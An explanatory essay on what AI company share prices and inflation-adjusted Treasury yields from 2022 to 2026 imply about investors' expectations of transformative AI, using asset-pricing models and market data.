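# High AI share prices and modest real interest rates: what the two markets imply about transformative AI

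## What do share prices and real yields say about expected growth?

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and a government bond is a promise to pay set sums on set dates. The prices of both depend on what investors expect, so economists have long tried to infer expectations from prices. This is harder than usual with AI because the two markets don't obviously reflect the same expectations. Since late 2022, the shares of AI companies and chipmakers have gained tens of trillions of dollars in value. Long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, have moved far less than we would expect under standard theory if investors thought AI was about to transform the whole economy.

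In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) reserve "transformative AI" for technology that has a large and lasting effect on living standards, either by changing what people can consume or by threatening human survival. The usual benchmark for the good outcome is economic growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal pace, and the bad outcome is extinction. A boom that makes a few firms very rich while the economy grows at 2% or 3% a year does not count as transformative.

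### Yields, premiums and the discount factor

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. Most bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, and inflation reduces what those dollars buy, so savers care about the real yield, which is the annual return after expected inflation. Real yields have been easy to observe since 1997, when the US Treasury began selling Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

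TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds, they include some protection against falling prices, and their yields include compensation for uncertainty about future interest rates (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*). The alternative, subtracting a forecast of inflation from an ordinary bond yield, is usually worse. Traders measure changes in yields in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

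Yields on bonds of different lengths also imply interest rates for future periods. If a five-year TIPS yields 1% a year and a ten-year TIPS yields 2%, the implied rate for the second five years, called a forward rate, is about 3% a year. Forward rates are useful when investors expect a change some years from now, because it should affect the rate for the later period and not the earlier one.

The risk-free rate is the return on an asset whose payoff is certain. No asset fully meets that definition, so short-term TIPS and Treasury bonds are the usual substitutes. Shares have far from certain payoffs, and investors expect to earn more on them. That extra expected return is the equity premium, for which Cochrane's *Module 11 Slides* uses an illustrative figure of about 8 percentage points a year.

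Cochrane's textbook chapter *Consumption-Based Model and Overview* uses the equation p = E(mx) to explain why risk earns a premium. The price p of any asset is the average, over all possible futures, of its payoff x multiplied by m, the stochastic discount factor. This factor is the value investors put today on one unit of consumption in each possible future. It is high in futures where they expect to be poor, because an extra unit matters most to them then.

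Suppose next year brings a boom or a slump with equal odds, and the discount factor m is 0.90 in the boom and 1.06 in the slump. A safe bond that pays 1 either way costs the average of m, 0.98, and returns about 2%. A share that pays 1.20 in the boom and 0.80 in the slump has the same average payoff, but it costs 0.964 because it pays least when investors most want the money. Its expected return is therefore 3.7%. The 1.7-percentage-point difference is an equity premium.

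The example also shows why bonds get so much attention in the AI debate. As Andrews and Farboodi point out, the price of a safe bond is just the average of m. A share price can rise either because investors value the future differently or because they expect bigger profits, and you can't tell which from the price alone.

### The rule for the safe real rate

The link between m and an interest rate comes from people's choices about how much to lend. Lending one more unit of consumption for a year makes a person slightly worse off now and slightly better off later, and people will adjust their saving until the loss and the gain balance.

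Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C, where γ (gamma) determines how fast that value falls as consumption rises. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

A loan at real rate r returns e^r units next year. The lender marks that down for impatience, at a rate ρ (rho), and for the chance δ (delta) that humanity does not survive the year. Balancing the cost today, C₀^(−γ), against the expected benefit next year gives

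1 = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

where C₁ is next year's consumption. If consumption growth follows a bell curve (in logarithms) with average g and standard deviation σ, the expectation on the right works out as e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of both sides then leaves the rule:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ

The first term is impatience. People who would rather have things now need a higher rate before they will lend.

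The second term, γg, matters most for AI. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. But not everyone can be a net borrower at once, so the interest rate has to rise until people are willing to put off the extra spending. A larger γ means people dislike uneven consumption more, so the rate must rise further. Economists often use the inverse, 1/γ, called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years when interest rates change.

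The third term instead lowers the rate, because people facing an uncertain future worry more about bad outcomes than they look forward to good ones, and so save as a precaution. The effect is small in ordinary times. If annual consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2%, σ² is 0.0004, and at γ = 2 the term is only 0.08 of a percentage point.

The last term covers only the risk of extinction. A yearly risk of 1% adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. The risk of a catastrophe that left survivors in poverty would tend to lower the rate, because it would give people a reason to save in safe assets.

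Here is the rule with ρ at 1%, σ at 2% and no risk of extinction. Growth and interest compound continuously.

| Expected growth | Safe real rate, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 16.0% | 31.0% | 60.9% |

Growth of 5% would be remarkable for a rich country, but at γ = 0.5 it moves the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which other influences could easily hide. The change in the bottom row is too large for other influences to hide.

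The rule has a poor record on the exact level of interest rates, though, so the levels it gives are unreliable. In Cochrane's slides, matching the historical equity premium requires γ to be above 25, and perhaps above 50. But at γ = 50, growth of 2% would by itself push the safe rate to 100%. Leaving precautionary saving aside, ρ would have to be minus 98% to bring the rate back down to the example's 2%. Part of the problem, as Cochrane explains in the textbook chapter, is that γ governs both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven consumption over time. More general versions of the rule separate the two. In most of them, higher expected growth still raises the safe rate, which is what the AI argument needs.

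### Fast growth or extinction

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a January 2023 blog post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people expected advanced AI within a decade or two. They wrote that the bond market did not reflect those expectations. If it did, long-term real rates would be high, because people would save less if they expected AI either to greatly speed up growth (raising g) or to go badly enough that they heavily discounted the future (raising δ). At the end of 2022, the 30-year US real rate was 1.6%.

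The prospect of rapid AI-driven growth raises share prices, but the risk of extinction lowers them because extinction would make shares worthless. Real interest rates, by contrast, rise with both prospects, so the two effects add up instead of offsetting each other.

Some direct evidence supports the less familiar half, that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite work from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and people then saved more and spent more on schooling. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These risks affect individuals rather than everyone at once, so the studies support the mechanism but don't test its effect on a country's interest rate.

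The post also models uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives. It uses published forecasts in which the yearly chance of arrival starts at 2% and rises to 4%, and assumes a 15% chance that the technology causes extinction. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30%. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9% with AI and 2.8% without it. Because even the rate without AI was well above the actual 1.6%, the post's argument relies on the roughly three-point gap between the two modeled rates rather than on their level.

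Three points is far less than the 31% in the table because uncertainty about growth limits how much bond yields should rise. Suppose investors put even odds on growth of 30% and growth of 2%, starting now and lasting thirty years. At γ = 1, the 30-year rate is about 5.3%, not the 17% you would get by applying the rule to average growth of 16%. If growth is fast, people end up some 8,000 times richer and a bond payment is worth almost nothing to them, but if growth is slow, the payment is worth as much as ever. The bond therefore loses about half its value today, which adds only 2.3 points a year to its yield over thirty years.

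A 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of 2% growth would have almost exactly the same effect. A bond's future payout is worth little to someone who will be dead or rich beyond all need by then, and Andrews and Farboodi formalize this with a discount factor of zero in both cases. This is why, in the post, raising the chance that AI proves fatal from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

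As a rule of thumb, the long real rate should rise by roughly the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within five years works out to about 13% a year, and in the post's model the 30-year rate rises by 13.0 percentage points. A 50% chance within ten years works out to about 7% a year, and the model gives a rise of 6.5 points. A 10% chance by 2043 adds only half a point, which no one could distinguish from the ordinary noise in bond yields. The argument is therefore strong only against confident predictions that transformative AI will arrive soon.

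The post became a paper in November 2023, and the current version, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, is dated June 2026. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, the core argument is unchanged, with the proviso that AI could also push rates down by making people less certain about their future consumption, which would increase precautionary saving.

The 2023 version already described other cases in which faster growth would not raise real rates. Growth raises rates by making extra consumption less valuable, and it need not have that effect. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that lifts everybody equally leaves them as keen to save as before. If AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, a very rich person might still badly want another dollar. Others have since disputed the prediction directly. In a model by the economist Caleb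 Maresca, growth rises to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

Halperin still holds to the original claim. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin added that companies borrowing heavily to build data centres should also push interest rates up. On this view, rates rise both because people save less and because firms want to borrow more.

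### Why faster growth can make shares cheaper

It's natural to assume that shares would soar if investors expected an AI growth explosion. They might not.

Start with what a shareholder earns. Whelan (2021), in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, splits the return on a share into the dividend and the change in price, each as a fraction of today's price. Let dividends grow at a steady rate g forever, and let investors require a steady return R. The price must then grow at g as well, so R = D/P + g, where D is the coming year's dividend. Rearranged:

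P = D/(R − g)

A company with a $1 dividend, a required return of 7% and growth of 2% is worth $20 a share. Raise growth to 4% and hold R where it was, and the share is worth $33. (The formula only works while R is above g. Otherwise the sum of future dividends has no limit.)

For a single company, holding R fixed is reasonable. For the whole economy it isn't, because the growth that lifts everyone's dividends also lifts everyone's consumption, and that raises the interest rate. Ignore risk, so that R is simply the safe rate ρ + γg, and suppose that dividends grow in step with consumption. Then the price-dividend ratio of the whole market is

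P/D = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Growth of g now adds g to the growth of dividends and γg to the rate at which investors discount them. Faster growth therefore raises share prices relative to current dividends if γ is below 1 and lowers them if γ is above 1. The table uses a ρ of 4% because, with a ρ of 1% and γ = 0.5, the market would have no finite price even at ordinary growth.

| Growth of the whole economy | P/D, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
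|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 5% | 67 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 30% | no finite price | 25 | 2.9 |

When γ is below 1, good news about growth raises share prices relative to dividends. At 1, the higher expected dividends and the higher discount rate cancel out. Above 1, the discount rate effect is larger, so the price-dividend ratio falls. Since the news doesn't change this year's dividend, share prices fall on the day it arrives, then rise quickly from that lower level as dividends grow. A 1% yearly chance of extinction acts like an extra percentage point of ρ, which at γ = 1 lowers the ratio from 25 to 20.

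Which column is right? Economists don't agree. According to Chow and colleagues, papers in macroeconomics often set the elasticity 1/γ below 1, and papers on asset prices typically set it above 1. They cite one estimate, from the behaviour of mortgage borrowers, of just 0.1. That is a γ of 10, at which a move from 2% to 5% growth would cut the price-dividend ratio by more than half. (One sentence of the 2023 paper has the condition the wrong way round. Its example with 0.1 is correct.)

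### One company is not the economy

A single company can still become much more valuable without a change in the interest rate. With γ = 2 and ρ = 4%, still without risk, and an economy growing at 2%, investors discount at 8% and an ordinary share sells for 16.7 times its dividend. If investors then learn that one small company's dividends will grow by 15% a year for ten years and by 2% after that, that company's price-dividend ratio rises to 48, nearly three times as high. The interest rate stays at 8% because total consumption has barely changed.

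The result reverses if every company's dividends follow that same path and consumption matches it. The discount rate is then 34% for those ten years, and the ratio for the whole market drops from 16.7 to 7.

The same applies to a whole sector as to a single company, as long as the sector's gains leave growth in total consumption roughly the same. Halperin allows for this possibility in the Mercatus Center interview: AI firms could make a lot of money in something like the late-1990s boom without economic growth getting anywhere near 30%.

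High AI share prices and modest real yields do not necessarily contradict each other. An AI share is a claim on the profits of particular firms, and its price can triple because investors expect those firms to take a larger part of an economy growing at its usual rate. A 30-year TIPS yield is the real return on postponing consumption for thirty years. It depends on how rich people in general expect to be, how uncertain they are about that, and how likely they think they are to be alive. In March 2026 Halperin put that yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, it corresponds to growth of a little under 2%. The puzzle is that investors are paying enough for AI profits to suggest they take the technology very seriously, yet they are lending for thirty years at a rate that leaves almost no room for AI to change how much everyone else can consume or whether they survive.

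## How much have AI shares risen, and how far have real yields moved?

Between November 2022 and July 2026, AI-related companies gained about $27 trillion in market value, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). The bank's count seven months earlier was about $19 trillion, so about 30% of the gain came in those seven months. AI doesn't account for all of the $27 trillion. The hyperscalers, the few large technology companies that build and rent out most AI computing capacity, also have big advertising and online retail businesses, which may have raised their share prices too.

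A share price is a company's earnings per share times the amount investors pay for each dollar of those earnings. In the first half of 2026, the rise came from earnings. Goldman Sachs found that forward-looking price-to-earnings ratios for the US market, which compare prices with the profits analysts expect, hadn't risen during the year. Valuations were already high by historical standards.

Even a flat ratio needs explaining, because the 10-year real yield rose by about 0.4 percentage points between the start of January and July. In the formula P = D/(R − g), a higher real yield raises R and so lowers the price of a given dividend. If profits and dividends move together, investors who kept paying the same multiple must have raised their expected annual growth rate by about 0.4 points or accepted a smaller equity premium.

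Good earnings don't prove that the share prices are right, because a large part of the profit comes from the building boom itself and could shrink when the spending slows. Goldman Sachs sees less risk of a pure "valuation bubble" than in the late 1990s, but possibly a growing risk of an "earnings bubble".

AI shares began to fall sharply in October. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Chipmakers did worse than the Nasdaq, with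 their PHLX index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

The Nasdaq stood at 24,187 on 4 December, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (December 2026). That is still more than twice its November 2022 level of around 11,000.

### Real yields since 2020

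Real yields have also risen a lot since 2020, but much of the rise came before the AI boom. The table gives monthly averages in percent unless otherwise noted.

| Date | 10-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| November 2021 | −1.06 | −0.44 |
| October 2022 | 1.59 | 1.71 |
| November 2022 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| October 2023 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| December 2024 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
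| July 2025 | 2.06 (one day, mid-July) | 2.61 |
| November 2025 | 1.84 (auction, 20 November) | 2.49 |
| May 2026 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| August 2026 | 2.40 | 2.97 (auction, 20 August) |
| October 2026 | 2.78 | – |
| 16 November 2026 | 2.92 (one day) | – |

The averages are Federal Reserve data. The 10-year series up to 2024 comes from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), and the 2026 months come from the 2026 edition of the same page and from ALFRED, FRED's archive. The 30-year series comes from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Among the other 10-year entries, the July 2025 figure comes from YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), the auction result from Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025), and the latest reading from EconoTimes'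 *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds, which is the return after inflation, rose from about −1% a year in November 2021 to 1.6% in October 2022. It's hard to credit AI with any of that rise, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the time to fight inflation.

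The next three years are puzzling because AI companies gained about $19 trillion in value while the 10-year real yield went from 1.52% to 1.84%. On 27 February 2026 the yield was 1.72%, its low for the first half of the year according to *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026), and only 0.2 points above its level at the start of the boom. It then climbed 1.2 points in less than nine months.

The 30-year yield has risen more steadily, and the gap between it and the 10-year yield gives a rough forward rate for years 10 to 30. Ignoring coupon payments, that rate was about 1.6% in November 2022, 2.8% in November 2025 and 3.3% in August 2026. The return that lenders demand for those later years therefore rose by more than a percentage point while the 10-year yield barely moved. Investors who expected transformative AI in ten or fifteen years would demand a higher return for those years, but so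 would investors who were worried about the public debt or had become warier of holding very long bonds.

### Is it a two-decade high?

By mid-July 2026 the 30-year real yield had reached 3.05%, the highest since the Treasury brought back 30-year TIPS in 2010, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). On 20 August the Treasury sold $8 billion of 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at auction since 3.465% in October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). That comparison covers fewer auctions than the dates imply, because the Treasury stopped issuing 30-year TIPS soon after the 2001 auction and didn't resume until February 2010.

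In November, the economist Robin Brooks, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote that the 10-year and 30-year real yields were both at their highest in more than two decades, as EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026) reported.

This is probably wrong for the 10-year yield, which stood at 2.92% on 16 November 2026. The yield averaged 2.89% in November 2008, and it was swinging so widely during the financial crisis that it almost certainly exceeded 2.92% on some days that month. "The highest in 18 years" is safer. The 30-year claim can't be checked against new bonds, because the Treasury sold none for most of that decade. Robertson (2026), in the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, described the 30-year yield of about 3% in August as near an 18-year high, presumably by counting older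 long bonds that were still trading in 2008.

Real yields are now high by recent standards. From 2010 to 2024 the monthly average of the 10-year real yield never went above 2.41%, and it spent long stretches below zero. The 16 November reading is about three times YCharts' long-term average of 0.99%.

Real yields are still far below what explosive growth would require. At 30% growth, the rule for the safe real rate gives 16% if γ is 0.5 and 31% if γ is 1. The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since November 2022.

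If AI caused all of that increase, which is a generous assumption, investors would be putting the chance that transformative AI arrives at about 1.4% a year. This uses the rule of thumb that long real rates rise by roughly that yearly chance. At 1.4% a year, the chance would be 13% within ten years and would take about fifty years to reach 50%. The forward rate for years 10 to 30 rose slightly more, by about 1.6 points, which would imply a yearly chance of 1.6% from the mid-2030s onward. These chances would be lower if deficits or the Federal Reserve explained part of the increase.

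The actual increase was 1.4 points, less than half the roughly three points that AI added to the 30-year rate in Chow and colleagues' 2023 model.

### The dot-com comparison

Real yields were much higher during the obvious precedent, the internet boom of the late 1990s. The 10-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.40% on 11 January 2000, according to Commodities Chart's *US 10-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026). Trading Economics' *United States 10 Year TIPS Yield* (2026) lists a record high of 4.41%. The 30-year yield also peaked at 4.40%, according to Advisor Perspectives.

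Share valuations peaked at about the same time. The economist Robert Shiller's price-earnings ratio, which divides US share prices by average profits over the previous ten years, reached about 44 in December 1999.

So high share prices and high real yields can occur together. In the simple model from the previous section, they do when investors expect faster growth for the whole economy and γ is below 1. The growth needn't be dramatic. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a real yield of 4.4% corresponds to growth of about 3.4% a year, compared with 1.9% for the yield of 16 November 2026. On this reading, bond investors were more optimistic about the general economy in January 2000 than they are now, even though today's boom is about a technology that some people expect to replace most human work.

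The January 2000 TIPS yield probably overstates the real interest rate of the time a little. TIPS were only three years old and few people traded them, so investors probably wanted some extra yield for holding a bond that was hard to sell. Advisor Perspectives also blames the low supply for exaggerated swings and patchy data in the 30-year series.

Shares also looked worse against bonds in 2000. At a Shiller ratio of 44, shareholders got about 2.3 cents of average yearly profit for each dollar they paid, while TIPS paid 4.4% after inflation. In the present boom, the ratio of earnings to share prices has fallen nearly to the real return on Treasuries, according to Government We Deserve's *How Recently Higher Interest Rates Affect Both The Nation's And Your Portfolios*, so it is still slightly above that return. The two comparisons may use different measures of profit, so the gap between them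 is only a rough guide.

Goldman Sachs compared the two booms on four warning signs from the 1990s: unusually high investment, falling profit margins, a jump in corporate borrowing needs, and a widening current account deficit (the amount by which a country's spending abroad exceeds its income from abroad). Only the investment boom is clearly present in 2026. US technology investment is now a larger share of GDP than at its 1990s peak, and the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly 50% more in 2026 than analysts had estimated six months earlier. Profit margins have risen, and the current account deficit has been shrinking. Outside AI, the economy is weaker than it was in the 1990s, which is consistent with the lower real yield. Real disposable income has grown much more slowly, and investment outside technology has been soft.

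### What raised yields in 2026?

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, charted the ten-year Treasury yield from 27 February to late September and found that most of its rise was in the real yield rather than expected inflation. The US war with Iran may have contributed, since it began around the start of that period. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that TIPS yields jumped sharply after two events unrelated to AI, the start of the war and the "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025.

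War and tariffs can raise real yields. If they push up prices, investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, and yields rise in advance. The Federal Reserve raised rates on 16 September 2026, for the first time since 2023, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026).

People who blame AI for higher yields mostly point to borrowing. Robertson reported, using LSEG data, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the other hyperscalers had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute told Reuters that the AI build-out had created a competition for capital with few recent precedents.

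Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. He thinks investors want extra yield because public debt is growing out of control. He doubts the hyperscaler explanation because companies as a group are far less deep in deficit than they were around the end of the dot-com boom, while public borrowing looks large by historical standards.

The level of borrowing supports Brooks more than the change in borrowing does. The US budget deficit for 2026 is about $1.9 trillion, and even at a full-year pace of $350 billion the hyperscalers' bonds come to less than a fifth of that. But the deficit was already about $1.8 trillion in 2025, so the government is borrowing perhaps $100 billion more than last year, while the hyperscalers are on course to borrow about $250 billion more. A deficit that was nearly as big the year before can explain a rise in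 yields only if investors have come to see it as more dangerous, which is possible and is what Brooks thinks has happened.

The Treasury's behaviour gives him some support. In August it said it would double its purchases of long-term government bonds, which shifts its debt toward short-term bills. Fortune (2026) reported that Brooks read this as a sign that US policy was now focused on stopping long-term borrowing costs from rising sharply. The announcement briefly lowered 30-year yields by about 9 basis points. Enna put the extra buying at about $2 billion a week, far too little to explain how yields moved over the year, though it did affect the August auction.

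Kirchner (2026), in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, thinks deficits are the least convincing explanation for rising bond yields. Across countries, the size of the public debt is a very poor predictor of yields, and US yields were higher in the late 1990s, when the federal government was running large surpluses. The US example shows that yields can be high without deficits, but not that deficits are harmless now. Kirchner prefers the more optimistic explanation that AI investment raises the demand for savings and that investors expect AI to make the economy more productive.

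Max Kitson, a strategist at Barclays, likewise told Reuters that relatively strong growth was an important factor, especially in the United States, as was the end of bond buying by central banks. But "strong" here means ordinary growth. In the same article, Ashok Bhatia, the investment chief at Neuberger, described growth of 1.5% to 2% as solid.

British and German real yields were also at their highest in more than a decade, which is evidence against a purely American cause. Savings cross borders, so investment in American data centres could raise German yields too. But a fund manager quoted by Robertson thought that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe.

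My reading would be a poor substitute for a proper decomposition of yields, but the timing does narrow things down.

The 10-year real yield fell over 2025, even though deficits were already large and the hyperscalers were already borrowing. It began rising around the start of the war and rose fastest as the Federal Reserve moved toward higher rates. Monetary policy is therefore a strong candidate to explain the rise in the 10-year yield, while debt and AI could explain more of the slower rise in the 30-year yield.

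### Borrowing is not the same as expected growth

The two AI explanations in this dispute have very different implications. When hyperscalers borrow hundreds of billions of dollars, they compete with everyone else for a limited pool of savings, and interest rates rise until enough people agree to lend. This can happen without anyone expecting the economy to grow faster, as long as the hyperscalers expect profits for themselves.

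Expected growth works through the savers instead, by way of the γg term in the rule. Only this effect is evidence that investors believe in transformative AI. If hyperscaler borrowing explained every basis point of the 2026 rise, bond prices would still be consistent with ordinary growth. (The two effects do overlap. People who spend less today to fund a data centre will spend more later, so their consumption grows faster too, but by a point or so a year and not by thirty.)

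The two effects should also appear at different horizons. A building boom that lasts until 2030 should mainly raise yields on bonds of up to ten years, while an expected growth explosion in the late 2030s should raise the forward rates for those years. The division isn't perfect, because long corporate bonds carry duration risk, the risk that their prices fall when interest rates rise. If companies sell many of these bonds, investors may demand a higher yield on all long bonds, including Treasuries. Kirchner cites a Dallas Fed paper that finds AI investment is adding a significant amount of this risk and warns against mistaking the result for an effect of government policy.

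### The sell-offs of October and November

Brooks called the November sell-off a perfect "natural experiment", an outside event that lets economists separate one cause from another. He argued that if the AI build-out had been driving up long yields, they should have fallen once investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres. The 2-year and 10-year Treasury yields fell that week, but the forward rate for years 10 to 20 didn't, so Brooks concluded that deficits, not AI, had pushed up long-term yields.

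The conclusion is too strong. A fall in the 2-year and 10-year yields would fit with the building boom having held them up. The forward rate covers roughly 2036 to 2046, when the current construction should be long over. Because that rate didn't fall, there is evidence against the idea that AI borrowing had raised yields on very long bonds, but little evidence about shorter ones.

It is also unclear whether the sell-off reduced how much investors expected hyperscalers to borrow. Matt King of Satori Insights had told Reuters in August that the big technology companies were using up their cash and would borrow more. A company with a falling share price and less cash may have to sell more bonds, at least for a while.

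The expected effect is also small. If AI borrowing caused half of the 1.2-point rise in the 10-year real yield since February, and the sell-off led investors to expect a tenth less of that borrowing, the yield should fall by 6 basis points, about as much as it moves on an ordinary day.

That week's other news included an election result and a jobs report. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, against a forecast of 70,000, and the 2-year yield rose 5 basis points on the day. Brooks sees this as support for his view. He argues that if AI were a big part of US growth, the yield should have risen by less than it does on average after a surprise of that size, and it didn't. But this is a single observation, and the jobs report would have pushed yields up whatever was happening to AI shares.

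Brooks used ordinary Treasury yields, which include expected inflation, but real yields are similarly hard to interpret. The 7-year real yield rose from 2.42% on 30 October to 2.51% on 4 November, then fell to 2.46% on 5 November, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 10-year real yield then rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% a week later. Brooks attributed the rise in real yields to tougher talk from the Federal Reserve and to lower expected inflation as oil-related pressures eased, EconoTimes reported. These forces moved real yields several times further in a week than the sell-off had.

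By contrast, three weeks earlier, on 15 October, the 10-year Treasury yield fell 9 basis points to 5.10% and the 30-year fell 10 to 5.43%, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected, which should have pushed yields up. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the fall to investors' fear that the AI boom would end, which led them to expect slower growth. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, but projected only $3.6 trillion.

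The 2-year yield barely moved that day. The 30-year yield fell slightly more than the 10-year, so the implied rate for years 10 to 30 must have dropped by about 10 basis points. That rate therefore fell during one AI scare and held steady during the next. Brooks thinks renewed debt trouble in the euro zone sent buyers into long-dated Treasuries in October, in which case that month's fall may have had little to do with AI. On Yardeni's account, AI does affect long yields, and other news hid the effect in November.

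Even on Yardeni's account, the growth at stake comes from building data centres, and a tenth of a percentage point is a small change. If investors had expected a growth explosion around 2040 and then stopped believing in it, the forward rate for those years should have fallen by whole percentage points. It did not fall by nearly that much in either month, while chip shares lost a quarter of their value. In those two months, investors mostly lowered their profit expectations for particular companies.

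## Can AI companies earn enormous profits while the economy grows at an ordinary pace?

AI companies can earn enormous profits while the economy grows at an ordinary pace if those profits are rents. A rent is profit above the normal return on capital, and a company can earn it only while something keeps competitors out. Investors who expect a few AI firms to earn large rents for decades can pay a lot for their shares without expecting everyone else to get much richer.

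Gonzalez, Montecino and Stiglitz (2025), in *Equity Prices Market Power and Optimal Corporate Tax Policy*, split a firm's share price into the value of its installed capital and the present value of its future rents, which they call "market power wealth". Market power wealth can grow without anyone building anything. For example, a company might have $100 billion of chips and buildings and earn only the normal return on them. If it gains the power to earn an extra $5 billion a year, growing at 2%, investors who require a 7% return will value that power at another $100 billion, doubling the company's value with no change in its chips or buildings.

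### Where the profit comes from

AI profit can come from new output, from other firms' profits or from workers' pay.

Most people picture AI profits coming from new output. An AI system might design a better battery, or let ten engineers do the work of twenty, freeing the other ten to make something else. The economy produces more, so somebody can consume more.

Profit can also move between firms. If an advertiser moves its budget from a newspaper to a chatbot company, the chatbot company's profit rises and the newspaper's falls.

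Finally, an employer might replace a translator on $60,000 a year with a $10,000 AI subscription. If the translator finds no other work, the country still has the same translations, but the employer keeps $50,000 of the translator's former pay and the AI company receives the other $10,000 as revenue. If the translator finds equally productive work elsewhere, total output rises, and this becomes a case of new output.

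Only new output raises total consumption and therefore the γg term in the rule for the safe real rate. Transfers change who consumes, which can affect interest rates through saving, but they don't make the economy grow.

Transfers of income to AI companies could support much higher share prices than today's. Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, or about $16 trillion a year, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If AI companies permanently captured a quarter of that while the economy grew no faster than usual, the income would be worth about $80 trillion at the same 7% required return and 2% growth, three times the gain so far. It's hard to imagine voters accepting this, but the example shows that share prices alone, however high, can't prove that investors expect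 faster growth.

### What a $27 trillion gain requires

Suppose investors require a real return of 7% a year on AI shares, which is roughly the 3% on long TIPS plus an equity premium of 4 points, and expect profits to grow by 2% a year after inflation. If companies pay out all their profit, the formula P = D/(R − g) gives

D = $27 trillion × (0.07 − 0.02) = $1.35 trillion a year

US GDP is about $33 trillion, so AI companies would need extra profit of roughly 4% of GDP. The effect on growth depends on where that profit comes from. The table assumes that any new output arrives evenly over ten years. The yield columns show the extra growth multiplied by γ, and the 30-year figures are a third as large because growth is faster for only ten of the thirty years.

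| Source of the $1.35 trillion | Extra growth (points a year) | Rise in 10-year real yield, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Rise in 30-year real yield, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output, all of it kept as AI profit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| New output, a third of it kept as AI profit | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Transfers from other firms or workers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are small numbers. At 30% growth, the US economy would add $1.35 trillion to its annual output in about two months.

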